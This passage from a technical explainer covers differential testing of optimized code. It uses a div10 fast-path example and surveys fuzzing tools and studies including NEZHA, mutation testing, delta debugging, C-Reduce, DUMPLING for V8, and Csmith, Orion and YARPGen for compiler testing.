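- **Coarse paths:** only the number of jumps each program made, including repeats. If a loop runs once more than before, the coarse description changes but the fine one may not.

NEZHA found 778 discrepancies, 764 of them among six libraries that check the certificates used for secure internet connections. The other 14 were in programs that read PDF files, compressed archives and executable files. Two of these let an attacker hide malware from the scanner ClamAV, which skipped certain files that other programs could open. The total overstates the number of separate bugs because Petsios and colleagues counted every distinct combination of return values in which some programs accepted an input and others rejected it, and a single bug can produce several combinations.

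Petsios and colleagues compared NEZHA with general-purpose fuzzers by letting AFL and libFuzzer generate certificates while testing only OpenSSL, then running all six libraries on the results. For the same number of inputs, NEZHA found 6 times as many discrepancies as AFL and 3.5 times as many as libFuzzer. Much of this advantage came from watching all six libraries instead of one. When libFuzzer was modified to measure coverage across all six, it found 400 discrepancies, against 491 for NEZHA guided by paths and 521 for NEZHA guided by outputs. The modified libFuzzer is the best comparison because it used the same mutations as NEZHA and differed only in its guidance. Without guidance, those mutations found no discrepancies. The modified libFuzzer also found 48 discrepancies that NEZHA missed.

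Knowledge of the certificate format still helped. Frankencerts, a tool that randomly recombines fields from real certificates, found only 10 discrepancies, but NEZHA missed 3 of them.

Guidance by outputs works only if the outputs are informative. When Petsios and colleagues limited three of the libraries to 32 different error codes, NEZHA found far fewer discrepancies, and with 16 it found none. `div10` has the opposite problem, because nearly every random input gives a new quotient. NEZHA would keep nearly every input and have no basis for choosing among them. Its method suits programs that accept or reject complicated inputs for many different reasons, while arithmetic fast paths benefit more from tests around the guard.

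### Checking that tests enter the fast path

Only one 32-bit number in 16,384 takes the fast path in the correct version of `div10`. If the tester runs a thousand uniformly drawn inputs, there is a 94% chance that none of them does. Every test then compares `n / 10` with itself and passes. To detect this, the tester can add a counter to each path:

```
if (n < 262144) {
    fast_count++;
    return ((uint64_t)n * 52429) >> 19;
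}
general_count++;
return n / 10;
```

After the run, both counters should be well above zero. If a fast path has several pieces, such as separate code for numbers of different lengths, each piece needs its own counter, and so does each way of satisfying a guard. SQLite's *Documentation Source Text* gives the example of a condition that is true if either of two bits is set. A test that sets only one bit leaves the other untested. SQLite's developers therefore put one `testcase()` macro for each bit before the condition, which lets them verify that the tests have covered both.

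Counters also reveal a guard that is too strict, which comparing outputs cannot do. The tester runs an input that the fast path should handle and checks which counter goes up.

If the fast path's counter stays at zero, the tester has to work out how to reach that path, which is difficult when the code is in an internal function that outside callers cannot use directly. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) automates this search for changed Python code. The tool traces the callers of a changed function back to public functions, gives the shortest routes to a language model, and has it write tests. It runs the tests on the old and new versions, tells the model which changed lines the tests missed, and asks for more tests until coverage is complete or stops improving.

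The tests ran 90.7% of the changed code on average and exposed a difference in behavior in 78.2% of 463 pull requests. The tool succeeded on 99 more pull requests than the earlier methods Hu and colleagues compared it with. Many pull requests are supposed to change behavior, so these figures measure how well the tests reach changed code, not how many bugs they find. A new fast path should leave results unchanged, so every difference would need an explanation.

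### Planting faults to test the harness

A tester can check whether the differential test works by deliberately breaking the fast path and seeing whether the test detects the change. This is called mutation testing. Each broken copy is a mutant, and the tests kill a mutant if they detect it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

The table below lists six mutants of `div10`, starting from the correct guard. The middle columns show the probability that a thousand random tests will kill each mutant. The last column shows whether testing the twenty numbers from 262,134 to 262,153 will kill it.

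| Planted fault | Wrong results | 1,000 tests, all 32-bit numbers | 1,000 tests below 300,000 | 20 numbers around the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard changed to "n below 300,000" | 3,786 | 0.09% | over 99.9% | killed |
| Guard changed to "n below 262,150" | 1 | 0.00002% | 0.3% | killed |
| Multiplier changed to 52,428 | 65,536 | 1.5% | over 99.9% | killed |
| Guard removed, fast path always taken | nearly all | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | killed |
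| Guard changed to "n at most 262,144" | 0 | 0% | 0% | survives |
| Guard never true, general path always taken | 0 | 0% | 0% | survives |

Uniform sampling hardly tests the fast path, as the finer faults show. A tester who planted only the most obvious fault, removing the guard, would wrongly conclude that uniform sampling works well.

The last two mutants survive because they never give a wrong result. The one that allows 262,144 through is harmless, so the tester can set it aside. The one that disables the fast path matters because it removes the speed gain. OpenDSA's course slides *Advanced Mutation Testing* describe a similar case in a function that raises a number to a power. The function has a shortcut for the exponent 1, and if a mutation disables it, the code for odd exponents returns the same answer. The slides recommend testing what the optimization is meant to improve, such as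 the number of steps. In `div10`, the path counters would expose the disabled fast path.

Programs can generate mutants automatically. A script at SQLite compiles the database engine to assembly language, changes one branch instruction at a time so that it either always jumps or never does, and checks that the test suite fails. Planting a fault in code that the fast path and the reference share is also useful. If the fault changes the results but the comparison still passes, the comparison cannot detect real bugs in that code either, and the tester needs a more independent reference.

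It is less certain how well a mutation score predicts success against real bugs. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that planted faults are valid substitutes, citing earlier research that found that they resembled real bugs and that higher scores went with fewer bugs found later. Dristi and Dwyer's results suggest some caution, since their tool caught every single-edit mutant that differed from its reference but missed 8% of the differing programs that a person or a model had written separately. A fast path usually has a different algorithm from its general path, so its bugs may be harder to find than a changed constant. A perfect score shows only that the tests catch the kinds of fault that were planted, though a surviving mutant that gives wrong results is clear evidence of a gap in the tests.

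## Running the comparison and sorting out disagreements

Once the tester has a reference, a rule for agreement and a supply of inputs, a short harness can run the comparison unattended. Most of the human work is finding out afterwards why the two programs disagreed.

### The harness

```
seed = new_random_seed()
record(seed, version(fast), version(reference))
start_generator(seed)

while time_left():
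    x = next_input()
    a = run(fast, copy(x), fresh_state(), fast_limit)
    b = run(reference, copy(x), fresh_state(), reference_limit)
    if b is a timeout:
        skipped = skipped + 1
    else if not agree(a, b):
        save(x, a, b, seed)
```

Here `fast` is the complete function, including its guard, and `run` returns a crash or a timeout as a result like any other.

The seed is the number that starts the random generator. The same seed produces the same inputs, so the tester can repeat a whole run after fixing a bug. Once somebody changes the generator, the seed no longer reproduces those inputs, so the harness also saves each input on which the fast path and the reference disagree.

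The reference needs a longer time limit than the fast path because it is usually slower. For example, a reference that divides by repeatedly subtracting 10 would exceed any limit suited to a fast path that multiplies. If the reference times out, the harness has no result to compare against and skips the input. A harness whose reference always times out will never report a divergence, but the count of skipped inputs will show the problem. If only the fast path times out, that is a divergence.

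Fresh state matters as much as a fresh copy of the input. FuzzJIT, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, calls a function before and after optimization within a single run of the engine. *DUMPLING* (Wachter, Gremminger and colleagues) found that all 54 differences FuzzJIT reported in ten three-day runs were false alarms. In 45 of them, the first call had changed a shared object that the second call then used. The others came from random numbers or code that measured the depth of the call stack.

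Starting a new process for every input guarantees fresh state but takes far longer than a division. For a function like `div10`, which keeps no state, the harness can test many inputs in one process and rerun only the diverging inputs in a new one.

### Shrinking a failing number

The first diverging input is seldom the easiest to understand. Shrinking means trying simpler inputs and keeping any that still diverges.

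Suppose `div10` has the faulty guard "n below 300,000" and the harness reports a divergence at 287,439. A common way to shrink a number is to try zero, then try subtracting half of the number, a quarter, an eighth and so on, down to subtracting 1. Whenever a smaller number still produces a divergence, the process starts again from that number.

| Current number | Numbers tried | First that still diverges |
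|---|---|---|
| 287,439 | 0; 143,720; 215,580; … | 287,159 |
| 287,159 | 0; 143,580; 215,370; … | 286,599 |
| 286,599 | 0; 143,300; 214,950; … | none |

After 40 tries, the shrinker is stuck at 286,599, although 2,445 smaller numbers also diverge. Only numbers ending in 9 diverge in this range. In the last round, the shrinker never subtracted a multiple of ten, so none of the numbers it tried ended in 9.

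A shrinker that subtracts powers of ten gets further. From 286,599 it goes down by ten thousands to 266,599, by thousands to 262,599, by hundreds to 262,199 and by tens to 262,149. It stops there, after 21 more tries in all, because 262,139 and 262,148 both agree with the reference. The smallest diverging input is therefore 262,149, just above the 262,144 at which the multiplier stops being reliable. Searching upward in the same way ends at 299,999, one below the limit in the guard. Together, the two results show the guard's current limit and where it should have been set.

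### Reducing files and programs

For a file or a program, simplifying mostly means removing parts. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) describe the standard method, delta debugging, in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*. Their algorithm cuts the input into two pieces and tests each piece alone. If neither fails, it cuts the input into smaller pieces and tests each one alone, then the input with each piece removed. It keeps whatever still fails and continues until removing any single element would make the failure disappear.

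A database script of eight commands might diverge only if it contains both the second and the seventh. Neither half diverges alone, nor does any pair of neighboring commands. Removing commands 1 and 2 ends the divergence, but removing 3 and 4 does not, so the algorithm drops 3 and 4. It then drops 5 and 6, switches to single commands, and drops 1 and 8, leaving 2 and 7.

The result is minimal only in the sense that removing any one remaining element makes the failure disappear. A smaller failing input may exist, because the failure might persist if two elements are removed at once. The method still works well in practice. When the Mozilla browser crashed while printing a page with 896 lines of HTML, Zeller and Hildebrandt's program reduced the page to a single tag, `<SELECT>`, in 57 tests.

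Removing text from a C program can replace the original problem with a different one. Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, give the example of a program that declares x, sets it to 2 and returns x + 1. If a reducer deletes the line that sets x, the program reads an uninitialized variable, which is undefined behavior. Two correct compilers may then produce different results, and the reducer will keep the useless program because the results still differ.

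The reducer C-Reduce combines deletion with a check that the program is still valid. It has more than 50 transformations, such as changing a constant to 0 or 1, or removing a parameter from a function and from every call to it. It applies them in turn until none makes further progress. For miscompilations, in which a compiler silently produces incorrect code, an outside tool checks each candidate for undefined behavior.

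Regehr and colleagues reduced 41 programs that triggered miscompilations and had a median size of 55,727 bytes. A reducer that only deleted lines brought the median down to 6,559 bytes in a median of 4 minutes, and C-Reduce brought it down to 192 bytes in 7 minutes. When they relied on compiler warnings and general-purpose checkers instead of the two specialized tools, 12 of the 41 reduced programs contained undefined behavior. Regehr estimates in *Isolating a Free-Range Miscompilation* that with no check at all, the chance of ending up with undefined behavior is roughly 100%.

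A test-case reducer's only information about a bug is the test it is given. In *Test-case Reducers Are Underappreciated Debugging Tools*, Tratt reduces a C program that gives different results when compiled with `FAST=0` and `FAST=1`. His test requires the slow version to print exactly the original output and the fast version to print something else. If it only checked that the two outputs differed, the reducer could drift to an unimportant difference. The drawback is that the test also rejects any simplification that changes the correct output. He limits each run to one second because reducers readily delete lines such as `i-=1` and create endless loops.

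Even a valid reduced program may trigger a different bug from the original. Miscompilations leave no error message to identify them, so Regehr and colleagues suggest fixing whatever bug the reduced program triggers and then running the original again.

### Finding the cause of a divergence

When two results differ, the cause may be a fault in the harness, a difference that the specification permits, an ambiguity in the specification, or a fault in the reference, the fast path or the guard. The checks below start with those that don't require knowing the right answer.

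1. Test the harness. Run the input again with each program in a new process, several times, and check that the input meets the function's preconditions. If the divergence disappears for good, leftover state probably caused it. If both programs vary from run to run, look for a clock or a random number in the input. Repair the harness and repeat the test. If only the fast path varies, don't dismiss the divergence, because code that reads uninitialized memory behaves this way.

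2. Read the specification. If it allows both results, relax the comparison for that kind of difference and no other. If people can reasonably read it in two ways, ask whoever maintains it, write the answer down, and correct the program that turns out to be wrong. Leave such inputs out of the comparison until there is an answer.

3. Work out the right result without using either program, by hand or from a property that the result must have. If the reference is wrong, correct it and rerun the earlier tests, since the fast path may have agreed with other wrong answers. Check the fast path's result separately, because both programs can be wrong.

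4. If the fast path returned the wrong result, find out whether its author meant it to handle this input. If so, the fault is in the fast path's own code. If not, the guard should have sent the input to the general path.

For 262,149, the faulty `div10` returns 26,215. Ten times that is 262,150, which is more than n, so the quotient is too large. The reference's answer, 26,214, passes the same check. The multiplier was never precise enough for this input, so the fault is in the guard. The obvious repair is to lower the limit to 262,144, but the programmer could also keep it at 300,000 and switch to the more precise multiplier that compilers use. If nobody recorded the intended range, the same bug can be described as a fault in either the guard or the fast path, and the programmer chooses a repair based on how much the speed matters over the extra range.

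Regehr and colleagues used two tools, KCC and Frama-C, to detect undefined behavior, and the tools sometimes disagreed about a program. A few disagreements came from bugs in the tools. Others arose because Frama-C is designed to accept common extensions to C that KCC rejects. A third group came from unclear passages in the C standard, such as whether one expression may assign to two fields that share a byte. Regehr and colleagues could not settle all of these, even after consulting experts.

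One bug often produces many divergences. Of the 16 divergences that Wachter and colleagues' fuzzer reported in its evaluation, 12 had the same cause. After fixing each bug, the tester can therefore rerun all the saved inputs and investigate only those that still diverge.

The reduced input should stay in the test suite. Regehr points out in *The Art and Science of Testcase Reduction for Compiler Bugs* that a reduced test case makes a good regression test, one that fails if an old bug returns. The test should store the correct answer, here 26,214, so that it still works if somebody later breaks the reference. Inputs that produced false alarms are also worth keeping, to check the comparison rule.

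### Encryption code at Quarkslab

Quarkslab built its fuzzer for cryptographic code from LibAFL, a library of reusable fuzzer components. One component runs two harnesses on the same input and combines the observations from both. The fuzzer can also compare a library with itself, because an input can include options that must not affect the result, such as whether to encrypt a message in place or into a separate buffer.

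Much of the design of Quarkslab's fuzzer responds to a weakness in an earlier tool, Cryptofuzz. Cryptofuzz stores each part of an input as a length followed by the data, but mutates the whole input as plain bytes, so a mutation that changes a length usually makes the input unreadable. Quarkslab's fuzzer mutates a structured input, so every input it generates reaches the library.

Quarkslab ran Cryptofuzz and the new tool on OpenSSL's symmetric encryption for two hours, using one processor core each. Cryptofuzz generated about twice as many inputs, but 92% of them were invalid. It completed 375,548 encryptions, while the new tool completed 3.15 million. About half of the new tool's inputs still failed to encrypt anything. This was deliberate, because supplying only correct key sizes would have left OpenSSL's own checks untested. The benchmark did not compare the tools' code coverage or the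 number of bugs they found.

The fuzzer found a buffer over-read (a read past the end of the data) and two bugs that made verification fail in two open-source projects. Quarkslab was still reporting them and did not name the projects or the causes. An ordinary fuzzer with a memory checker can detect an over-read, so only the two verification bugs could have required a comparison to find.

Comparing outputs can reveal bugs that don't cause crashes. In one OpenSSL encryption mode, the assembly code once used a "jump if below" instruction where it needed "jump if below or equal", and under some circumstances left bytes unencrypted. Quarkslab cites this as a bug that differential fuzzing could find. A fuzzer that only checks for crashes could miss it.

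Cryptographic libraries often contain several such assembly routines, each for a different kind of processor. A harness tests only the routines used on the machine it runs on, which Quarkslab lists as a limitation of existing tools. Testing them all requires a separate run for every configuration, which is laborious.

### Comparing states inside a JavaScript engine

V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, starts by running a program in an interpreter, which is the general path. It compiles frequently used functions to faster machine code, the fast path, based on assumptions such as a variable continuing to hold small whole numbers. Guards throughout the compiled code check these assumptions, and if a check fails, V8 returns to the corresponding point in unoptimized code.

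Google and Mozilla already compared what programs print with and without optimization. This comparison misses a wrong value unless the value later affects the output. Some fuzzers therefore insert statements that report the values of variables, but those statements can prevent the optimization under test.

DUMPLING records the internal state of V8, a JavaScript engine. To leave compiled code safely, V8 must be able to rebuild the variables and objects that the interpreter would have had at that point. DUMPLING makes V8 do this at every check where compiled code might exit, saves the result, and then lets the compiled code continue. It adds these recording steps after all optimizations have finished, so they don't interfere with the optimizations. If V8 optimized anything, DUMPLING runs the program again with the optimizing compilers off and saves the state at the same places.

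The saved states do not match one to one, because a check inside a loop may point back to a place before the loop, so one run can record a state many times where the other records it once. DUMPLING requires that both runs make the same number of function calls, and that every state from an optimized call also appear in the unoptimized run of that call.

DUMPLING compares objects in detail, including their properties' attributes, so it can find bugs that comparing printed output would miss. In one bug it caught, a class added a property to an object that already had one of the same name. The interpreter correctly marked the property as enumerable, meaning that a loop over the object's properties would include it, but the optimized code did not. The test program never stored the object in a variable, so its printed output could not have differed.

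Wachter and colleagues found ten bugs in V8. Eight were new, and the other two were crashes of its internal checks that the developers already knew about. One of the new bugs had been in V8 since November 2022 and made an optimized shift of a large integer return 0 instead of −1. Google paid $11,000 for the report. Another new bug was in the interpreter, and replaying V8's own test suite with the state comparison was enough to expose it.

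In ten three-day runs per tool, DUMPLING found four bugs, and JIT-Picker, an earlier differential fuzzer, found two of the same four. JIT-Picker executed almost twice as many programs and covered slightly more code, so DUMPLING's closer comparison is the more likely explanation for its lead, though four bugs against two is a small sample. The difference in false alarms is larger. Only ten of JIT-Picker's 6,823 reports were real, and all ten had the same cause. Wachter and colleagues found no false alarms among DUMPLING's 16 reports. They had changed V8 to return fixed values for things like the time, and the fuzzer saved a difference only if it reappeared when both runs were repeated.

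Comparing at this depth required 4,580 lines of changes to V8, and few fast paths could support it. It works in V8 because V8 can always translate its optimized state into the interpreter's. Two unrelated algorithms for the same task may have nothing to compare until they finish. For example, the product computed inside `div10` has no counterpart in a loop that repeatedly subtracts ten.

### Replacing the reference at WhatsApp

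In a rewrite, the reference is the program being replaced. Meta (2026) describes a rewrite of wamedia, the WhatsApp media library that checks files before they reach the phone's own software. The library began as C++ code for formatting MP4 videos. In 2015, a flaw in Android let malicious media files attack phones, and WhatsApp's developers extended wamedia to detect files that broke the MP4 standard. Because wamedia automatically processes files from strangers, they later rewrote it in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors.

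Meta wrote the complete Rust version alongside the C++ one rather than converting the library piece by piece, and used differential fuzzing, unit tests and integration tests to make sure the two were compatible. The Rust version has 90,000 lines, including tests, and replaced 160,000 lines of C++, excluding tests. Meta reports that the new version was faster and used less memory, and now distributes it to billions of devices.

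Meta doesn't say how many divergences it found or how many bugs were in either version, so its account is evidence that a large project relied on the method, but not of how much the method caught. Testers should also interpret disagreements differently in a rewrite like this. If a malformed file crashes the C++ version and the Rust version rejects it, the reference is at fault, and matching it would defeat the purpose of the rewrite. If the Rust version accepts a file that the C++ version rejects, the new code may have lost a check that protects users, even though neither program crashed.

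## Testing compilers with randomly generated programs

A C compiler can produce a slow and a fast version of the same program. With the option `-O0` it does little optimization, and with `-O2` or `-O3` it rewrites the program to run faster. Both versions should print the same output, so a tester can give the compiler a program as the test input and use the `-O0` version as the reference for the optimized one.

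Optimizations also have guards. Yang and colleagues describe a typical optimization as having three parts: an analysis that collects facts about the program, a safety check that decides whether a rewrite is valid, and the rewrite itself. The safety check is the guard, and a faulty one was the most common cause of the bugs they found. For example, a compiler may shorten the condition

(x == c1) || (x < c2)

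to x < c2 if c1 is less than c2, because the second test then covers the first. One version of LLVM compared the two constants as unsigned numbers. It read −3 as 4,294,967,293, concluded that 0 was smaller, and shortened "x is 0 or x is below −3" to "x is below −3". The two conditions disagree only when x is 0.

Regehr points out in *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild* that unoptimized code is a good reference because most compiler bugs do not affect it. *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025) cites earlier studies of GCC and LLVM that also found optimization more error-prone than the compilers' other stages. But unoptimized code can be wrong too. Yang and colleagues found 23 bugs in GCC and LLVM that appeared with optimization switched off, 11 of which produced wrong code. A second compiler can catch these, since different compilers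 rarely miscompile the same program.

### How Csmith builds a program

Random text would almost never compile, so Csmith builds each program from a grammar for a large part of C. It first invents some data structures, then starts writing a single function and repeats these steps:

1. It chooses what to write next. At the start of a statement, the options include an assignment, an `if`, a loop and a `return`. A table gives each option a probability, and a filter rejects options that do not fit, such as a `continue` outside a loop. After a rejection, Csmith draws again.
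2. If the choice needs a variable, a function or a type, Csmith picks an existing one or creates a new one.
3. If the choice has parts of its own, such as the condition and body of an `if`, Csmith generates each part in the same way.
4. It updates its record of what each pointer may point to.
5. It runs its safety checks on the new fragment. If they pass, the fragment stays. Otherwise, Csmith deletes it and restores its records.

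When Csmith generates a call to a function that does not exist yet, it generates that function before finishing the current one. Once the function it started with is complete, Csmith adds a `main` function that calls it, computes a checksum of the global variables and prints the result. A harness compiles the program with several compilers or compiler settings, runs each version and compares the checksums.

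Yang and colleagues tuned the 80 probabilities by hand until the programs had a balanced mix of features. They targeted the middle end, the part of a compiler that optimizes the intermediate representation. Csmith therefore doesn't generate extra parentheses, which disappear before the optimizer runs.

### Giving every program a single meaning

Different checksums prove that a compiler has a bug only if C allows just one result. This function, which exposed the bug in Ubuntu's version of GCC, meets that condition:

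```
int foo(void) {
    signed char x = 1;
    unsigned char y = 255;
    return x > y;
}
```

C converts both values to `int` before comparing them, so the function checks whether 1 is greater than 255 and must return 0. The faulty compiler's code returned 1, which would be correct if the eight bits of 255 were read as the signed number −1.

A program in which signed arithmetic overflows does not meet the condition, because C permits compilers to produce inconsistent results for it. For example, when `x` is the largest `int`, 2,147,483,647, compilers of the time evaluated `(x+1) > x` as true but computed `x+1` as the most negative `int`.

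The C99 standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior and 52 kinds of unspecified behavior. Where behavior is unspecified, such as the order of evaluating a function's arguments, the compiler may choose among several options and need not choose the same one each time. Csmith must generate programs that have no undefined behavior and whose checksums don't depend on unspecified behavior.

Csmith avoids some hazards by never generating the code that causes them. It gives variables a value when it declares them, forbids jumps over those declarations, and doesn't let functions call themselves.

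Avoiding other hazards requires static analysis, which examines code without running it. Suppose Csmith has written `p +` and is about to add a call to `func`, which may change p. C allows the program to read p either before or after the call, so Csmith discards the call and generates something else. It also tracks pointers to local variables, because such a pointer becomes invalid when the variable's function returns.

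Loops make this analysis harder, since a later line can make an earlier one unsafe:

```
int i;
int *p = &i;
while (...) {
    *p = 3;
    ...
    p = 0;
}
```

On the first pass through the loop, `*p = 3` stores 3 in `i`, but on the second it is unsafe because `p` no longer points anywhere. Csmith checks each line on its own while writing the loop, then analyzes the whole loop when it is finished. If it finds a problem, it deletes code from the end of the loop until the program is safe. This is about three times as fast as analyzing the entire program before adding each piece.

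For the remaining hazards, Csmith puts checks into the generated program. It forces array positions into range, tests pointers before using them, and replaces risky arithmetic with calls to wrapper functions. A wrapper for signed addition could look like this:

```
int safe_add(int a, int b) {
    if ((b > 0 && a > INT_MAX - b) ||
        (b < 0 && a < INT_MIN - b))
        return a;
    return a + b;
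}
```

If the sum would overflow, the function returns `a`. Any replacement value works as long as every compiler has to produce it. Such wrappers are easy to get wrong, and Yang and colleagues found that several existing safe-arithmetic libraries performed undefined operations in their own checks.

C99 also leaves 114 choices, such as the size of an `int`, to the compiler, which must document them. Realistic programs can't avoid all of these, so the tester should compare only compilers that make the same choices. Otherwise, the same program may correctly print different checksums when compiled with a 16-bit `int` and a 32-bit `int`.

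The generator can also have bugs. In *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated*, Cuoq (2011) reports that development versions of Csmith sometimes produced programs with undefined behavior that still compiled and ran normally. The analyzer Frama-C revealed these mistakes, and Csmith's programs also helped find bugs in Frama-C.

### What Csmith found

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. GCC had 79 of these bugs and LLVM had 202. GCC's developers gave 25 of their 79 the highest priority, which blocks a release. Each of the five commercial compilers both crashed and produced wrong code within a few hours of testing. Each reported bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines.

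Yang and colleagues also ran a million programs through ten versions of LLVM and eleven of GCC, at five optimization levels. The share of programs that crashed the compiler fell by a factor of at least a thousand from the worst versions to the best. The later versions included fixes for bugs that Csmith had found, so part of this improvement is specific to the kind of program Csmith generates. They could not count the separate bugs behind the wrong checksums, because nobody had a reliable way to match a wrong result to its cause.

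To find the best size for a test program, Csmith's developers ran the tool for 24 hours at each of several sizes. Programs averaging 81 KB exposed the largest number of distinct crashes. Large programs spread the compiler's startup time over more code and combine more language features. But compiler developers won't read an 81 KB bug report, so the tester has to reduce the program first.

Csmith also found more distinct crashes than earlier generators. In a week on identical machines, it found 86, compared with 33 for the next best and 9 for McKeeman's.

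Csmith's random programs exposed bugs but barely increased code coverage. Adding 10,000 of them to each compiler's own test suite raised the share of lines executed from 75.13% to 75.58% for GCC and from 74.54% to 74.69% for Clang. The existing tests already ran most of the code that Csmith reached, but without the combinations of values that made that code fail.

### Testing a verified compiler

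CompCert gave a different result. The first wrong code that Csmith found in it came from this function:

```
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is a signed 0 or 1, so −1 is always smaller and the function must return 1. CompCert 1.6 returned 0, as an unsigned comparison would. This bug and five like it were in a part of the compiler that had not been proved correct. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover conversions of this kind. As of early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler Yang and colleagues tested in which they could not find a bug that generated wrong code.

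In *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, Le, Afshari and Su later tested CompCert with another method, though less intensively than they tested GCC and LLVM. They too found bugs only outside the verified parts. The failure of two different methods to find bugs in the verified parts is good evidence that the proof works. The comparison with GCC is not quite fair, however, because CompCert supports only a subset of C and performs fewer optimizations, so there are fewer places for bugs to occur.

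### What Csmith misses

The 2011 version of Csmith did not generate strings, floating-point numbers, unions, recursion, function pointers or dynamic memory allocation, so it could not find bugs that depended on them. It was also poor at checking whether a compiler accepts everything in the C standard. About 10% of its programs appeared to run forever. Yang and colleagues accepted this and used a timeout, because programs that always finish would need simpler loops and could not expose a compiler that wrongly makes an endless program terminate.

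Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) argue in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* that the safety checks also hide code the compiler could otherwise have optimized. An optimizer may look for a pattern such as two additions in a row, but in a Csmith program it may find two function calls with conditions inside.

Every generator also eventually finds few new bugs in a given compiler. After Csmith seemed to reach this point with GCC and LLVM, other methods still found many bugs in them. A long run without failures may therefore mean only that the generator has exhausted the kinds of program it can produce.

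### Equivalence modulo inputs

A tester can also create test programs by altering an existing program in ways that should not affect its output. Suppose a program calls `div10` only with 1,234, so the line `return n / 10` never runs. Deleting that line can't change what the program prints. But the compiler runs before the inputs are available, so the deletion gives it a different function to analyze and optimize.

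Le and colleagues call this equivalence modulo inputs. Two programs P and Q are equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if

Q(i) = P(i) for every i in I.

Two programs P and Q are equivalent on a set of inputs I if they give the same result for every input in I. They may behave differently on any other input. If P and Q are equivalent on I but their compiled versions give different results for some input in I, the compiler has miscompiled at least one of them.

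Orion compiles a program without optimization, runs it on a chosen set of inputs, and records its output and which lines ran. It then creates variants by randomly deleting some of the statements that never ran. Orion compiles each variant at several optimization levels and compares its output with the recorded output, so it needs only one compiler. If the original program has no undefined behavior on those inputs, neither do its variants, because Orion removes only code that doesn't run. This avoids most of the work that went into Csmith, and Orion needed only about 1,500 lines of code, compared with some 40,000 for Csmith.

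A bug in GCC shows why deleting unused code can matter. After reduction, and with the variables renamed for clarity, the failing variant amounts to this:

```
int x, i, enter, stop, result;

int main(void) {
    for (i = 4; i > -30; i--)
        while (enter)
            while (1) {
                result = x > 2147483647 - i;
                if (stop)
                    break;
            }
}
```

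Because `enter` is 0, the innermost loop never runs, and the program should finish immediately. Nothing in the inner loops changed `i`, so GCC moved the subtraction `2147483647 - i` out to the outer loop, which does run. When `i` reaches −1, the subtraction overflows. GCC then treated this overflow, which it had introduced, as undefined behavior in the source program and produced code that runs forever. In the original program, GCC had left the subtraction in place because other statements in the innermost loop changed `i`, but Orion deleted those statements.

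In another case, Orion started from a small program in GCC's test suite that passes three-byte structures to a function that checks their contents. Orion removed five of the ten checks, which made the function small enough for Clang to copy into its caller. Two optimizations then conflicted. One loaded the three bytes as a four-byte number. The other treated that read as undefined because it went past the end of the structure, and left out the instructions that should have filled the structure in.

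In eleven months, Orion found 147 confirmed bugs, 79 in GCC and 68 in LLVM, and developers had fixed 110 of them by March 2014. Ninety-five were miscompilations, 33 were crashes, and 19 made the compiler hang or run very slowly. Le and colleagues note that Orion found about as many miscompilations in GCC as Csmith had found over several years. But Orion depended on Csmith for most of its starting programs. Of the 195 bug reports Le and colleagues filed, 191 came from variants of Csmith programs, three from compiler test suites, and one from an open-source project. The Csmith programs averaged 4,590 lines, including 1,327 that never ran and that Orion could therefore delete.

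Le and colleagues expect bugs found by altering real programs to be more relevant to users, but almost all the bugs they reported came from altering artificial programs. This weakens one argument for the method. Altering open-source projects also produced many wrong results, but they managed to reduce only one of the failing programs, a variant of the compression program gzip that caused a crash. The others were too large to report.

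Later tools extended the idea. Athena also inserts code into the parts of a program that don't run. Hermes, which Sun, Le and Su introduced in *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation*, changes code that does run. In *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) report that the three tools found more than 1,600 bugs in GCC and LLVM, about 550 of them miscompilations.

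### YARPGen

Like Csmith, YARPGen generates new programs, but it avoids undefined arithmetic without using wrapper functions. It gives each input variable a fixed value and tracks every variable's value as it generates the program. This is possible because the standard version of YARPGen generates no loops, so it can always determine which branch an `if` will take.

When an operation would be undefined, YARPGen replaces it with a similar, safe one. For example, if x is 2,147,483,647 and y is 1, it changes `x + y` to `x - y`. It changes `x / y` to `x * y` if y is zero, and `-x` to `+x` if x is the most negative number. Livinskii and colleagues checked these replacements by trying all 4-bit values, and proved some of them for 32 and 64 bits with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied.

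YARPGen puts the input values in one file and the code under test in another, and the compiler processes the two separately. This prevents the compiler from using the values to calculate the answer in advance and skipping most of its optimizations.

Because YARPGen tracks every value, it could also write the correct result into the test. Livinskii and colleagues decided against this because a reducer would have to change the program and the correct result together. They compared results across compilers instead, which let them use an ordinary reducer.

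YARPGen's other main feature is a set of generation policies, which make particular optimizations more likely to apply. One of LLVM's rewrites, for example, turns

(x & c1) ^ (x & c2)

into x & (c1 ^ c2), where & and ^ combine numbers bit by bit. Independent random choices would seldom produce this pattern, since it needs two bitwise operators, the same variable twice and a constant on each side. In some regions of a program, YARPGen therefore uses only bitwise operators. It also reuses earlier constants and expressions, and favors small numbers and numbers near the limits of a type. For each program, it redraws 23 probability distributions, so one program may consist mostly of 8-bit variables and the next have hardly any.

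Livinskii and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often nine LLVM crashes appeared when YARPGen ran for 72 hours with the policies and 72 hours without. Four crashes appeared only with the policies, although two of them appeared just once. Of the other five, three were more frequent with the policies and two without. YARPGen had originally found all nine crashes, which may favor its usual settings. The policies also made some optimizations less frequent, so Livinskii and colleagues suggest switching them off for part of the testing.

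In two years, YARPGen found 83 new bugs in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's C++ compiler. Of these, 106 were miscompilations and 115 were crashes. Eleven of the GCC and LLVM bugs were only partly fixed. The program in each bug report worked again, but YARPGen soon found others that still failed.

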